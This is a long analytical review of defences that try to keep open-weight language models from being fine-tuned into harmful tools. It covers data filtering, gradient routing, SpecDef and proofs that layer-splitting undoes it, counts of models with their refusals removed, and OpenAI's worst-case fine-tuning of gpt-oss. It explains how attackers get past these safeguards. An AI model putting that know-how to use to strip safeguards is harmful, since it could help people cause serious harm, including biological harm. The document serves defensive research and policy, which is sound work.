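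Much larger models may be better at reconstructing missing knowledge, at least where it follows from general principles. A good chemist can often predict a reaction that no textbook describes, but can't deduce an experimental result that depends on unknown details. The *Deep Ignorance* models were small and had no training in following instructions or working through problems step by step, so their results don't show how much a leading open-weight model could reconstruct. If it could reconstruct most of a subject, the attacker would need little or no data, and the main obstacle that filtering creates would disappear.

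### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

A developer who filters a subject out of a model no longer has a version that vetted researchers can use. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues named in 2024, is meant to confine the knowledge to a small set of weights that the developer can delete before release. When training reaches a passage labeled dangerous, the program blocks some of the usual weight updates so that the passage mainly changes those weights. One pretraining run can then produce a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

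The approach might also cope better with labeling mistakes. Once part of the model specializes in a subject, it may absorb related passages that nobody labeled. If a filter misses those passages, the whole model can learn from them. Ethan Roland and colleagues applied the idea to models of 50 million to 5 billion weights in *Modular pretraining enables access control* (July 2026). According to Maiwald and colleagues, Roland's team also found that larger models lost more of the unwanted ability.

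If the separation works, someone who downloads the reduced model has to teach it the missing subject, as with a filtered model. But if the deleted weights leak, anyone with the reduced model can put them back without collecting data or training.

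## A proved limit on slowing down training, February 2026

In February 2026 Rosati and colleagues posted a preprint, submitted to the machine learning conference ICML, in which they try to settle whether improved versions of a whole class of defenses could succeed, including ones that nobody has built. These defenses lower the convergence rate, which is how quickly training reduces a model's error, counted in training steps. The researchers present a defense of this kind that ordinary training could not overcome. They then prove that an informed attacker can undo its mechanism, with effort that grows slowly as the developer strengthens the defense.

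### Why steep ground needs small steps

The slope of the loss shows which way is downhill, but it is only reliable close to the current weights. Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights change. For a single weight w and the loss ½ × c × w², the curvature is c and the slope is c × w, so the update rule becomes

new w = w − η × c × w = (1 − ηc) × w

If c is 100 and η is 0.01, w reaches its best value, zero, in one step. If η is 0.03, each step multiplies w by −2, so w overshoots zero and ends up twice as far away. Such training diverges, and the model soon produces nonsense. To prevent this, η has to stay below 2/c.

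A real model has billions of weights, and the steepest direction limits the step size for all of them. Suppose a second weight has a curvature of 1. With η at 0.01, that weight covers 1% of its remaining distance in each step and needs 69 steps to get halfway. If the steepest curvature rises to a million, η has to fall to about a millionth, and the second weight needs about 693,000 steps to get halfway.

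Rosati and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of steps that plain gradient descent needs:

k = (L × ‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² ÷ ε²

Here k is the number of steps, θ₀ is the set of starting weights, and θ* is a set of weights at which the slope is zero. The bars denote the distance between θ₀ and θ*. L is the fastest rate at which the slope can change, which is at least as large as the steepest curvature, and ε is how close to zero the slope must get before training counts as finished. On a bowl-shaped surface, k grows with the square root of L for the best possible method that uses only slopes, so making L a million times larger multiplies the steps by 1,000.

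The formula gives a number of steps that is always enough, so a large k does not prove that every attack will be slow. The limit on step size is a more direct obstacle, because computers store weights with limited precision and very small steps therefore have no useful effect. According to Rosati and colleagues, many language models stop learning when η is below about a millionth. If a developer can force attackers to use a smaller η than that, no step size will work for them.

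### Three ways to slow training

A developer could try to leave the model in a bad local minimum, where the loss is high but any small change to the weights raises it further. Rosati and colleagues reject this approach because such minima are rare in large networks and finding one is computationally infeasible. An attacker could also escape the minimum by adding random noise to the training steps.

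A developer could instead try to increase the distance ‖θ₀ − θ*‖, but methods designed to do this have not worked. A pretrained model is already close to weights that would do well on most new tasks, which is why fine-tuning takes so little compute.

That leaves L, which a developer can raise as far as they like. But the case against the other two options comes from earlier research and experience, and the preprint does not prove that they cannot work.

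### Steeper weights, same answers

The method for raising L is called SpecDef, short for spectral deformation. In an earlier workshop paper, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues presented SpecDef as a lock on all further training and compared it to digital rights management, the copy protection used on films and music.

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can stretch a list. The preprint proves that the largest curvature of the loss is at least this value multiplied by factors that depend on the data and the rest of the network. Unless those factors are close to zero, a matrix that stretches lists more makes the loss surface curve more sharply.

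SpecDef greatly increases the stretch in a few matrices and places next to each one a new matrix that shrinks its output by the same factor. The effect is easiest to see with single numbers:

output = b × a × x

With a = 3 and b = 2, the output is 6x. With a = 3,000,000 and b = 0.000002, it is still 6x, so someone using the model would notice no difference. But if a training step raises b by 0.001, the output becomes 6.003x in the first version and 3,006x in the second.

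Applying SpecDef to ten layers of a 20-billion-weight model takes less than 15 seconds. Scores on four general tests changed by at most about one point, even when the multiplier was a billion.

### Tests on two language models

The main test used the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model, which has 8 billion weights. Rosati and colleagues started from a version in which an unlearning method called ELM had suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology, and applied SpecDef to five layers with a multiplier of 10,000. They then used the same attack as on the filtered model, with its target of 60% accuracy and limit of 510 steps. These are the average results at the lowest and highest learning rates, with some of the comparison defenses:

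| Defense | η = 0.000001 | η = 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% after 93 steps | 61% after 10 steps |
| ELM | 61% after 120 steps | 67% after 20 steps |
| RepNoise | 47% after 510 steps | 65% after 33 steps |
| TAR | 31% after 510 steps | 62% after 66 steps |
| ELM with SpecDef | Broke down after 10 steps, at 20% | Broke down after 10 steps, at 20% |

Seven of the nine earlier defenses on Llama lasted all 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, but all nine failed at the highest. Testing only the lowest rate could have made those seven look durable. With SpecDef, the model broke down at all five rates tested, meaning its error on ordinary text at least doubled. SpecDef's designers count this as a success for the defense, though the attacker can start again from a spare copy of the model.

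SpecDef needed a larger multiplier to stop an attacker from undoing refusal training. A multiplier of 1,000 helped the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, the attack on the unmodified model took 293 steps, but with SpecDef it ended after 33 on average and left the model slightly more harmful. Steeper slopes speed up training as long as the steps do not overshoot. The multiplier had to reach a million before every run at every learning rate broke the model.

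The larger test used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with 20 billion weights, and compared SpecDef only with the unprotected model. LoRA fine-tuning brought the unprotected model to the 60% target in 193 to 580 steps, depending on the learning rate. A multiplier of 1,000 did not reliably prevent this, but with 10,000 every run broke down within 10 steps.

On the 8-billion-weight model, Rosati and colleagues tried three training methods that estimate the curvature and adjust their steps to it, which might help them cope better. The best, Muon, sometimes succeeded at a multiplier of 1,000, but at 100,000 it broke the model in every run. Two of the three methods were very effective against the earlier defenses.

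### Theorems 7 and 8

These attackers all used standard training methods and left SpecDef's changes in place. The preprint's two main theorems are about an attacker who knows the curvature has been raised and can rearrange the weights before training.

Theorem 7 says where the extra curvature must be. It considers networks that alternate between weight matrices and simple fixed functions called activations, and makes two assumptions:

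- The activations don't magnify differences between their inputs by much, and their first two derivatives, where these exist, are similarly limited.
- There is a limit to how large the input data can be.

Under these assumptions, any method that can raise the steepest curvature without limit while leaving the outputs nearly unchanged must work by changing the weight matrices. Curvature is built up from products of the data, the activations and the matrices. The data and activations are bounded, so only the matrices can supply an arbitrarily large factor. Common language models also have other components, such as attention, which combines information from different parts of a text. Rosati and colleagues argue that the result extends to these components under mild technical conditions, and that any exceptions would be very unusual designs.

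Theorem 8 limits what it costs to undo such a change. Let M be the largest stretch in any of the network's n weight matrices, and let k be a whole number. The attacker can reduce the largest stretch to

M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1) × n layers, without changing the network's outputs. This works because a large multiplication can always be split into several smaller ones. Multiplying by a million once gives the same result as multiplying by 100 three times, but in the second case no single matrix stretches anything by more than 100. For M = 1,000,000:

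| k | Largest stretch left | Layers added for each original layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 |

The proof shows that each matrix stretches less, but not that training returns to its old speed. In the example with single numbers, splitting a into smaller factors leaves b as sensitive as before, because the effect of b depends on the product of those factors. Rosati and colleagues also found that moderate stretches in many layers can multiply into very large slopes. So the claim that an attacker can restore fast training depends partly on their experiments.

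Training recovered in those experiments. When SpecDef had changed a single layer of the 8-billion-weight model, one to three added layers were enough to undo multipliers from 100,000 to a billion. In a model of 360 million weights with every layer changed, undoing a multiplier of 10 million enlarged the network to about 5 billion weights. Each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, and memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes. The experiments did not include an attack on a fully protected large model.

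SpecDef is weaker than the theorem suggests because an attacker can combine each enlarged matrix with the one that compensates for it, as SpecDef's designers acknowledge. Sakamoto and colleagues say an informed attacker can detect and reverse any lock based on such rescaling with negligible effort. The theorem matters more for a future defense whose changes are hidden too well to simply reverse, though splitting the matrices would still reduce the stretch.

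### What encryption has that this lacks

Suppose an attacker needs the largest stretch to be no more than 10. The required k is then the base-10 logarithm of M, which is the number of zeros in M when M is a power of 10. If a developer raises M from a million to a trillion, the stretch becomes a million times larger, but k only rises from 6 to 12.

Encryption works the other way round. With a key of six decimal digits, an attacker who tries every possibility needs up to a million guesses, and with twelve digits up to a trillion. The developer's work barely changes in either case:

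| Zeros in M, or digits in the key | Splitting the matrices: value of k | Guessing the key: number of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1,000,000 |
| 12 | 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 38 | 38 | 10³⁸ |

A 38-digit key is roughly as strong as the 128-bit keys in common use. Adding a digit to the key multiplies the work of guessing it by ten, but adding a zero to M only requires the attacker to add one more layer for each original layer. Encryption is so strong because attacking it takes far more work than using it, and defenses that rely on curvature don't have this gap.

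A linear increase can still be expensive for a small group. Suppose fine-tuning a model with a trillion weights normally costs $7,000 and pretraining it costs $700 million. If undoing the defense makes the model ten times as large and fine-tuning ten times as expensive, the attacker pays $70,000 and needs much more memory. That could stop two programmers with a rented machine, but $70,000 is only a ten-thousandth of the cost of pretraining.

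### A safety setting and a security setting

Rosati and colleagues distinguish two settings in which a developer might want such a defense. In the safety setting, nobody is trying to defeat it, and the developer wants to keep users from removing a safeguard by accident. In the security setting, motivated attackers have varying skill and money, though not enough to pretrain or distill an equivalent model. The researchers recommend raising curvature only in the safety setting. They write that in the security setting, the method would deter attackers with little skill or money but would not prevent a state from developing weapons.

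Even when used for safety, SpecDef has a serious drawback, because it blocks training on every subject. A hospital that wants to fine-tune a model on its own records would have to remove SpecDef first, which would leave the model unprotected. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might slow training only on certain kinds of data. Until then, the method mainly suits developers who want people to run a model but not train it.

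### Which defenses the theorems cover

Theorem 7 covers only safety methods that can raise curvature without limit. At one point the preprint states a broader claim than it proves, that any safety method that maximizes the time needed for harmful training is vulnerable to the layer-splitting attack.

TAR, RepNoise and the other earlier defenses that Rosati and colleagues measured work differently. Their matrices stretch about as much as the original model's, with no value above roughly 15. These defenses seem to leave the model on a flat part of the loss surface, where ordinary steps have little effect. Slightly increasing the curvature undid this. At one setting, a model defended with RepNoise reached only 46% after 510 steps, but with steeper weights it reached 63% after 26. This is further evidence against these defenses, but Theorem 8 does not explain their failure, and the preprint says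 its framework does not rule them out as a class.

The theorems also don't cover the lock that Sakamoto and colleagues proposed in May 2026, because it increases the computing resources needed for each training step, not the number of steps. Sakamoto and colleagues doubt defenses that try to make the loss surface hard to train on, but for a different reason. They argue that if a developer uses training to find weights that resist training, an attacker can use the same information about the surface's slopes to move away from those weights.

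They tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, using 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. No run found much steeper weights that still gave the same outputs. Simple rescaling produces such weights immediately, but it is easy to reverse. Weights that might be harder to reverse seem hard to find. One tiny network is limited evidence for this, but the result fits the measurements of TAR and RepNoise, whose designers also relied on training.

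Theorem 8 does not apply to safeguards that rely on missing knowledge or cryptographic locks, because splitting matrices can make training faster but does not supply facts or reveal keys. Rosati and colleagues recommend research on secure hardware and on functional encryption, in which a key reveals only the result of a chosen computation. They do not show that either would protect weights that people can freely download.

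Some later defenses avoid the problem by assuming a weaker attacker. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes releasing a model with a small safety-critical part protected, for example by encryption, while users can train the rest. It excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected part, arguing that these attacks require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. Someone who holds all the weights can try any of them.

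### Extensions and replies since February

No one seems to have published a rebuttal or an independent check of the two theorems. Researchers still pursue delay as a goal, for example in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026), presented at a computer vision conference in June.

The main extension came in October 2026 from a partly different group, again led by Domenic Rosati. The group used an example to prove that removing information does not guarantee slow recovery. In it, the developer sets the weights of the final layer to zero, so the model gives the same output for every question, and that output contains no information about the correct answers. In one version, a single training step restores the ability. But the layers below may still contain everything the model had learned about the subject, so the example is weak evidence about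 a model that never learned the facts.

They also experimented on the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models. They rescaled pairs of matrices, much like a and b in the earlier example, so that each model kept its outputs but trained faster or slower. After 293 steps of fine-tuning on biology questions, the average accuracy over three runs was:

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
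|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to train slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to train faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's reported resistance was "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the way its weights happened to be scaled. That conclusion seems too strong. After rescaling, the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered model on questions it had trained on but remained 6 points behind on new ones, and three runs are too few to tell whether that gap is real. A fairer comparison would also rescale the unfiltered model to train as fast as possible. The experiment shows that the number of steps an attack takes is a poor measure of how much knowledge a filter removed, since rescaling can change that number without changing what the model knows.

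## Released weights cannot be repaired, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on an online forum, and others passed them on through file-sharing networks. Meta asked websites to remove some copies, but by then people were running the models on their own machines. LLaMA had no refusal training. Its main safeguard was the application process, which the leak made permanently ineffective.

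A developer who chooses to publish a model's weights can't take them back. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which was later downloaded more than 3 million times a month. If someone finds a serious fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI can publish a corrected version but can't withdraw the old one.

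This might not matter much for a fault like flattery, since most users would prefer the corrected model, but an attacker looking for a weak safeguard would keep the faulty one.

### What changes after release

The weights stay the same after release, but the cost of attacking them does not:

recovery cost at time t = min over methods known at t of (price of that method at t)

People rarely forget a published attack method, so the list keeps growing. The cost of an attack can rise only if prices go up or something attackers rely on, such as a dataset, becomes unavailable. The first attacker may also have to pay to discover a method that later ones can read about. TAR's protected weights, for example, have been public since 2024, and anyone attacking them now can start from other researchers' published tests.

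The cost of an attack can fall sharply without any new method. In the earlier example with invented prices, attacking a filtered model without a lock cost $300,000 for experts and $15,000 for computing. Suppose that a year later a university publishes a dataset for students that covers most of the subject, reducing the cost of experts to $40,000. The year after that, a new model can write most of the remaining material from published papers, and experts cost only $5,000. The total has fallen from $315,000 to $20,000, although the price of computing has not changed.

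Developers already train models on text generated by other models. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used data from existing open models in the final phase of training its own model, Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A model might refuse to write dangerous material for training, but an attacker can choose one that has been altered so that it doesn't refuse.

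### How far altered models have spread

Several groups have counted models whose refusal training people have deliberately removed. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, identified 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The number of new ones, apparently per month, rose from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only about 17% of the 11,598 as breaking its content policy.

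The security firm 10a Labs separated newly altered models from compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and lists 3,471 newly altered models and 8,164 copies, or about 2.4 copies for each. A tool that automated most of the work became available in November 2025:

| | Before the tool | After the tool |
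|---|---|---|
| Period | 22 months | 4.5 months |
| Newly altered models per month | about 89 | about 338 |

The number of people or groups who had altered at least one model grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

In a May 2026 Financial Times report, which appeared as The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reporters removed the refusals from a Meta model in less than ten minutes, without special hardware. The maker of the tool they used told them he had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. He also claimed more than 3,500 altered models and 13 million downloads for the tool. Those figures are his own, and he has an obvious interest in reporting large ones. But WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from the same month, found a similar trend, with Hugging Face listing over 6,000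 models altered by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024.

10a Labs argues that deleting a model from its original page achieves little, because copies remain in other accounts and on other sites. Takedowns could achieve somewhat more than this implies, judging by the firm's own figures. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them, responsible for 11%, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. A host that closed all three could remove about half of the copies it carries, though not the files people have already downloaded.

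These counts measure supply, and many altered models probably get little use. 10a Labs also looked for software that uses altered models and found 1,643 projects, about 30% of which relied on a single family of models. The firm classified 411 as explicitly malicious. New projects began to multiply in mid-2025, before the automated tool appeared, as installation became easier. The availability of usable copies may therefore matter more than the number of altered models.

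There is some evidence that people use models with the guardrails removed. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026) reports that two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, spent 293 days examining open models on machines that anyone could reach over the internet. They found thousands of installations, including hundreds whose owners had explicitly removed the guardrails. The search would have missed models on private machines.

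The counts of altered models show that refusal training no longer meaningfully protects published weights, but they don't measure how quickly people could restore knowledge that a developer had thoroughly filtered out.

### Whether AI agents replace expert skill

Some people expect AI agents, models that plan and carry out computer work with little supervision, to let people without expertise attack safeguards. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do work that once took a senior data scientist, according to WXXI News. His company tests models for developers, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but the Financial Times reporters needed only ten minutes, which supports this claim.

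However, both cases involve ordinary software that repeats a fixed procedure. The jump from 89 to 338 models a month also reflects this kind of automation. No one seems to have published a 2026 measurement of how much an agent helps an unskilled person defeat a safeguard. A useful experiment would give beginners the same protected models with and without an agent, then compare their success rates and costs.

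Refusal training is already easy to remove, so an AI agent can save an attacker very little effort there. It could help more against defenses like TAR, where the attacker may have to try dozens of settings and notice when training has gone wrong. Agents seem well suited to this work because it is routine engineering and each attempt can be scored.

The difficult part of attacking a filtered model is collecting accurate material on the missing subject. An agent that could write this material from its own knowledge would already have the capability, so the attacker could ask it for help directly. An agent that knew less could still find and organize papers, but a beginner might not notice if it got the science wrong. Agents therefore probably reduce the need for programming skill sooner than the need for expertise in the subject.

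### What does not get worse with time

Time also helps defenders in some ways, because a released model's capability is fixed and newer models soon overtake it. On Artificial Analysis's general capability index, gpt-oss-120b scored 24 in July 2026, eleven months after its release, while the newly released Inkling scored 41, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*. Few attackers would now choose gpt-oss if Inkling's safeguards were equally weak.

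The safeguards in gpt-oss matter less once an attacker has moved to a better model, but the overall danger is no lower. A model that could help with a serious crime in 2025 can still do so in 2030, and may help a little more because people can connect old weights to better search tools and other software.

Later releases can benefit from attacks on earlier ones. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), researchers had to study open weights directly to learn how shallow refusal training is. A developer who reads that research can try filtering instead, or decide not to release a particular model.

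Defenses outside the model can also improve after release. If a company fixes a flaw in its software, a model stripped of its safeguards can no longer exploit that flaw. Thinking Machines notes that the winners of a US government competition in automated cyberdefense fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI has fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss to screen content against a written policy. Such defenses help only if people install them, and many computers run old software for years.

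### Testing what gpt-oss could become

A developer who can't repair a model after release has good reason to test modified versions of it beforehand. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested a version trained to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

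They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build an equivalent model from scratch. Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards successful attempts:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and general ability stayed about the same.
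2. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions and laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors into some of the procedures for gpt-oss to find.
3. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition problems in a working computer environment.

They then compared the result with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of risk. A model reaches "High" in biology if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

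| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|
| Four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on the other three |
| Biology tests by SecureBio, an outside group | About the same on average |
| Professional-level hacking problems | Worse |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Neither succeeded without hints |

Most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped much on the hacking tests, because gpt-oss had never refused them and rarely found anything useful online. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level problem to solve 75% of them.

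OpenAI had also filtered the pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. This seems to have made little difference, because o4-mini, a similar model trained without the halving, did about equally well in biology. *Deep Ignorance* got much better results with a filter that removed every flagged document, so OpenAI's filtering may have had little effect because it left so much biology in.

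On the SecureBio tests, the fine-tuned model beat DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, by about 3 to 5 points. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

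The study could also have underestimated gpt-oss. The training sets were small, the surrounding tools were simple, and the team did not try further pretraining on the documents that had been filtered out. Above all, the result is an estimate of the worst case in August 2025. OpenAI used its best methods at the time, but someone with the same weights in 2028 may have better ones, and no one can recall the model if the estimate proves too low.

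METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth, clear criteria for "High" risk, only partly addressed. OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close the fine-tuned model came to them. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than those in OpenAI's scenario, or a legitimate biology company that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result.

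Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in comparing a new model with those already available. If each release is only 3 points better than the last on some dangerous skill, each can look acceptable, but ten releases in a row add 30 points. They recommend also considering a model's absolute capability.

### Inkling and release in stages

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026. The model has 975 billion weights (Thinking Machines, *Inkling*, 2026). Before release, the company ran its own safety tests on Inkling and a smaller version, gave four outside organizations early access for testing, and fine-tuned the models to bring out their worst-case capabilities. It concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

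Like OpenAI, Thinking Machines judged a release partly by what someone else could turn the model into. But it did not think it was enough for a model to avoid advancing the most dangerous capabilities. It also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make existing harmful capabilities easier to use.

Thinking Machines also favors releasing a model in stages, because it can withdraw access that runs through its own servers. It can first let a limited group use the model, then let customers fine-tune it under supervision, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced on 5 November that customers could immediately fine-tune the company's next model on its service. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety tests.

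A week's delay gives testers a chance to find obvious faults while the company can still fix them. It gives defenders little time to prepare, and testers can't find attacks that researchers will invent a year later. A longer closed stage would help more with both, but customers would have to wait longer for the weights. Thinking Machines says a staged release need not end in publication, but as of July it had not set out what evidence would lead it to withhold the weights.

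## How much durability would be worth having

Developers can't recall a model once it is published, so they have to decide before release which attackers its safeguards should stop and for how long. Four levels of durability cover most of the attackers people worry about.

### Four levels of protection

At the lowest level, the safeguard survives ordinary customization. If a hospital spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a model on its own records, for example, the model still refuses to help with poisons. This is the safety setting that Rosati and colleagues described, in which nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard. Durability at this level would prevent a business from unknowingly giving its customers a harmful chatbot. The safeguard has to last as long as people use the model, but new attack methods hardly matter because the hospital isn't looking for them.

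The second level stops a casual user, who has a free evening, no budget and no relevant training. Such a user can download one of the thousands of models that other people have already altered, so the safeguard also has to defeat nearly every hobbyist who would share an altered version. Reaching this level would prevent a good deal of opportunistic crime, including the production of sexual images of children. Casper (2025) says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that offenders favor open models for this because they run offline, with little moderation.

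The third level stops a skilled attacker with about $10,000, such as a lone extremist with a science degree or a small gang of fraudsters. Such an attacker can rent processors and try many training settings. A safeguard this durable would probably meet the second level too, since few hobbyists would spend $10,000 on a model and then give it away. Judged by computing costs alone, no safeguard that researchers have measured comes close to the third level.

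A safeguard at the fourth level stops a funded group, such as a wealthy terrorist organization or a criminal syndicate. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker of about this size, with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. A safeguard can reach this level only on a model that costs more to rebuild than the group can spend. It would still not stop a government that can train its own models.

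### A $10,000 barrier that lasts three years

The 2026 essay *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts numbers on the third level for biological risks. It treats a safeguard as a way to gain time for other defenses and examines what it would take to gain three years. Its author developed the idea in discussions with Aaron Maiwald, who later led the study of filtered protein models.

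The calculation needs a rate at which attacks get cheaper. The essay uses two estimates from Epoch AI: a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year, and better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given performance by about 3 times a year. Together they reduce costs by 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 times a year. A safeguard that must still cost an attacker $10,000 after three years then has to cost this much today:

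hardware progress only: $10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000

hardware and algorithms: $10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $740,000

The essay rounds the second figure to $700,000. It estimates that the longest attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model, which has about 7 billion weights, cost $200 in computing. The safeguard would therefore have to be about 140 times stronger to meet the lower target and 3,700 times stronger to meet the higher one. Maiwald and colleagues later put the same attack at about $50, which makes both gaps four times as large.

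A larger model might close the gap without any new invention, because each training step costs more. The essay assumes that the cost follows a power law:

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)ᵏ

Here C₀ is the cost of breaking the safeguard on a model with N₀ weights, and C is the cost on a model with N weights. The exponent k describes how quickly the cost rises with size. If k is 1, a model ten times larger costs ten times as much to attack, and if k is 2, it costs a hundred times as much. Solving for k gives

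k = log(C/C₀) ÷ log(N/N₀)

For a 70-billion-weight model, N/N₀ is 10, so k is simply the base-10 logarithm of C/C₀. These are the exponents needed for a $10,000 barrier to last three years, with the two yearly rates of decline:

| Cost to break at 7 billion weights | 70 billion, 1.4× | 70 billion, 4.2× | 700 billion, 1.4× | 700 billion, 4.2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
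| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The essay's author knew of no published measurement of k, but the protein models now give a rough one. Between 150 million and 3 billion weights, a twentyfold increase in size, the computing needed for recovery grew by a factor of 32 to 83, so k was about 1.2 to 1.5. With a starting cost of $200, an attack on a 70-billion-weight model would cost $3,000 to $6,000, which is below $10,000 on the day of release. An attack on a 700-billion-weight model would cost about $40,000 to $180,000, which meets the lower target but not the higher one.

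These extrapolations are shaky. The exponent may have been as low as 0.7 over the last increase in size, and language models may not behave like protein models. A high exponent also could not continue indefinitely, because an attacker would pretrain a model of the same size once that cost less than the attack. Developers usually increase the training data along with the number of weights, so the cost of pretraining grows with an exponent of about 2. If an attack cost $200 at 7 billion weights and k were 3.6, attacking a 700-billion-weight model would cost nearly $3 billion, while pretraining it would cost about $900 million, based on the $90,000 estimate for the *Deep Ignorance* model.

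### How fast rebuilding gets cheaper

Even the best possible safeguard can't cost more to break than the model costs to rebuild, and that cost is falling as well. The essay's example is Evo 2, a model with 40 billion weights that its developers trained on the DNA of more than 128,000 species. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. The essay puts its training cost at about $10 million. The time for a cost to fall by some factor is

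years = log(factor) ÷ log(yearly rate)

If the cost of rebuilding Evo 2 fell by a factor of 4.2 each year, it would drop below $100,000 after 3.2 years and below $10,000 after 4.8 years. The essay gives about 4 and 6 years, somewhat longer than its own rate implies. If only hardware improved, the same declines would take about 14 and 21 years.

The 4.2 figure suits this question better than the earlier one about breaking a safeguard. Estimates of algorithmic progress compare different models to measure how much computing it takes to train any model to a given level. Someone fine-tuning weights from 2026 is limited to that model's design, so a better design discovered in 2028 doesn't help them. They benefit fully from cheaper processors, and to some degree from better training data or training methods. The cost of fine-tuning a fixed model therefore probably falls by a factor of between 1.4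 and 4.2 a year, while the rebuild cost falls by the full factor of 4.2.

For example, suppose a model costs $100,000 to fine-tune past its safeguard and $10 million to rebuild. After three years of hardware progress, fine-tuning costs $36,000. If the cost of rebuilding falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, it reaches $135,000, so fine-tuning is still cheaper and the safeguard still determines what an attacker pays. If it falls by a factor of 14 each year, rebuilding costs $3,600 and the safeguard no longer matters.

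### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

Two analyses from December 2025 suggest that the faster decline is a real possibility. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined results from 38 tests into one capability score. It used three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with computing when the training recipe stays the same, and attributed the remaining improvement to better algorithms and data. Its central estimate is that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year. The three families gave very different answers, so the range around that factor runs from 1 to 50.

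The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, took a more direct approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability scores, its Technical Governance Team found the models that had reached the score with the least computing so far, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average across the scores was about a 60-fold fall per year, and the median was 16-fold. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

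The method has obvious weaknesses. One score had only two models on its trend line, and another gave an implausible decline of 30,000 times a year. A commenter objected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had driven the result. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* left them out and got 44 times for the average and still 16 for the median, and the commenter withdrew that claim. The commenter also pointed out that developers increasingly tune new models to do well on tests, which would exaggerate progress.

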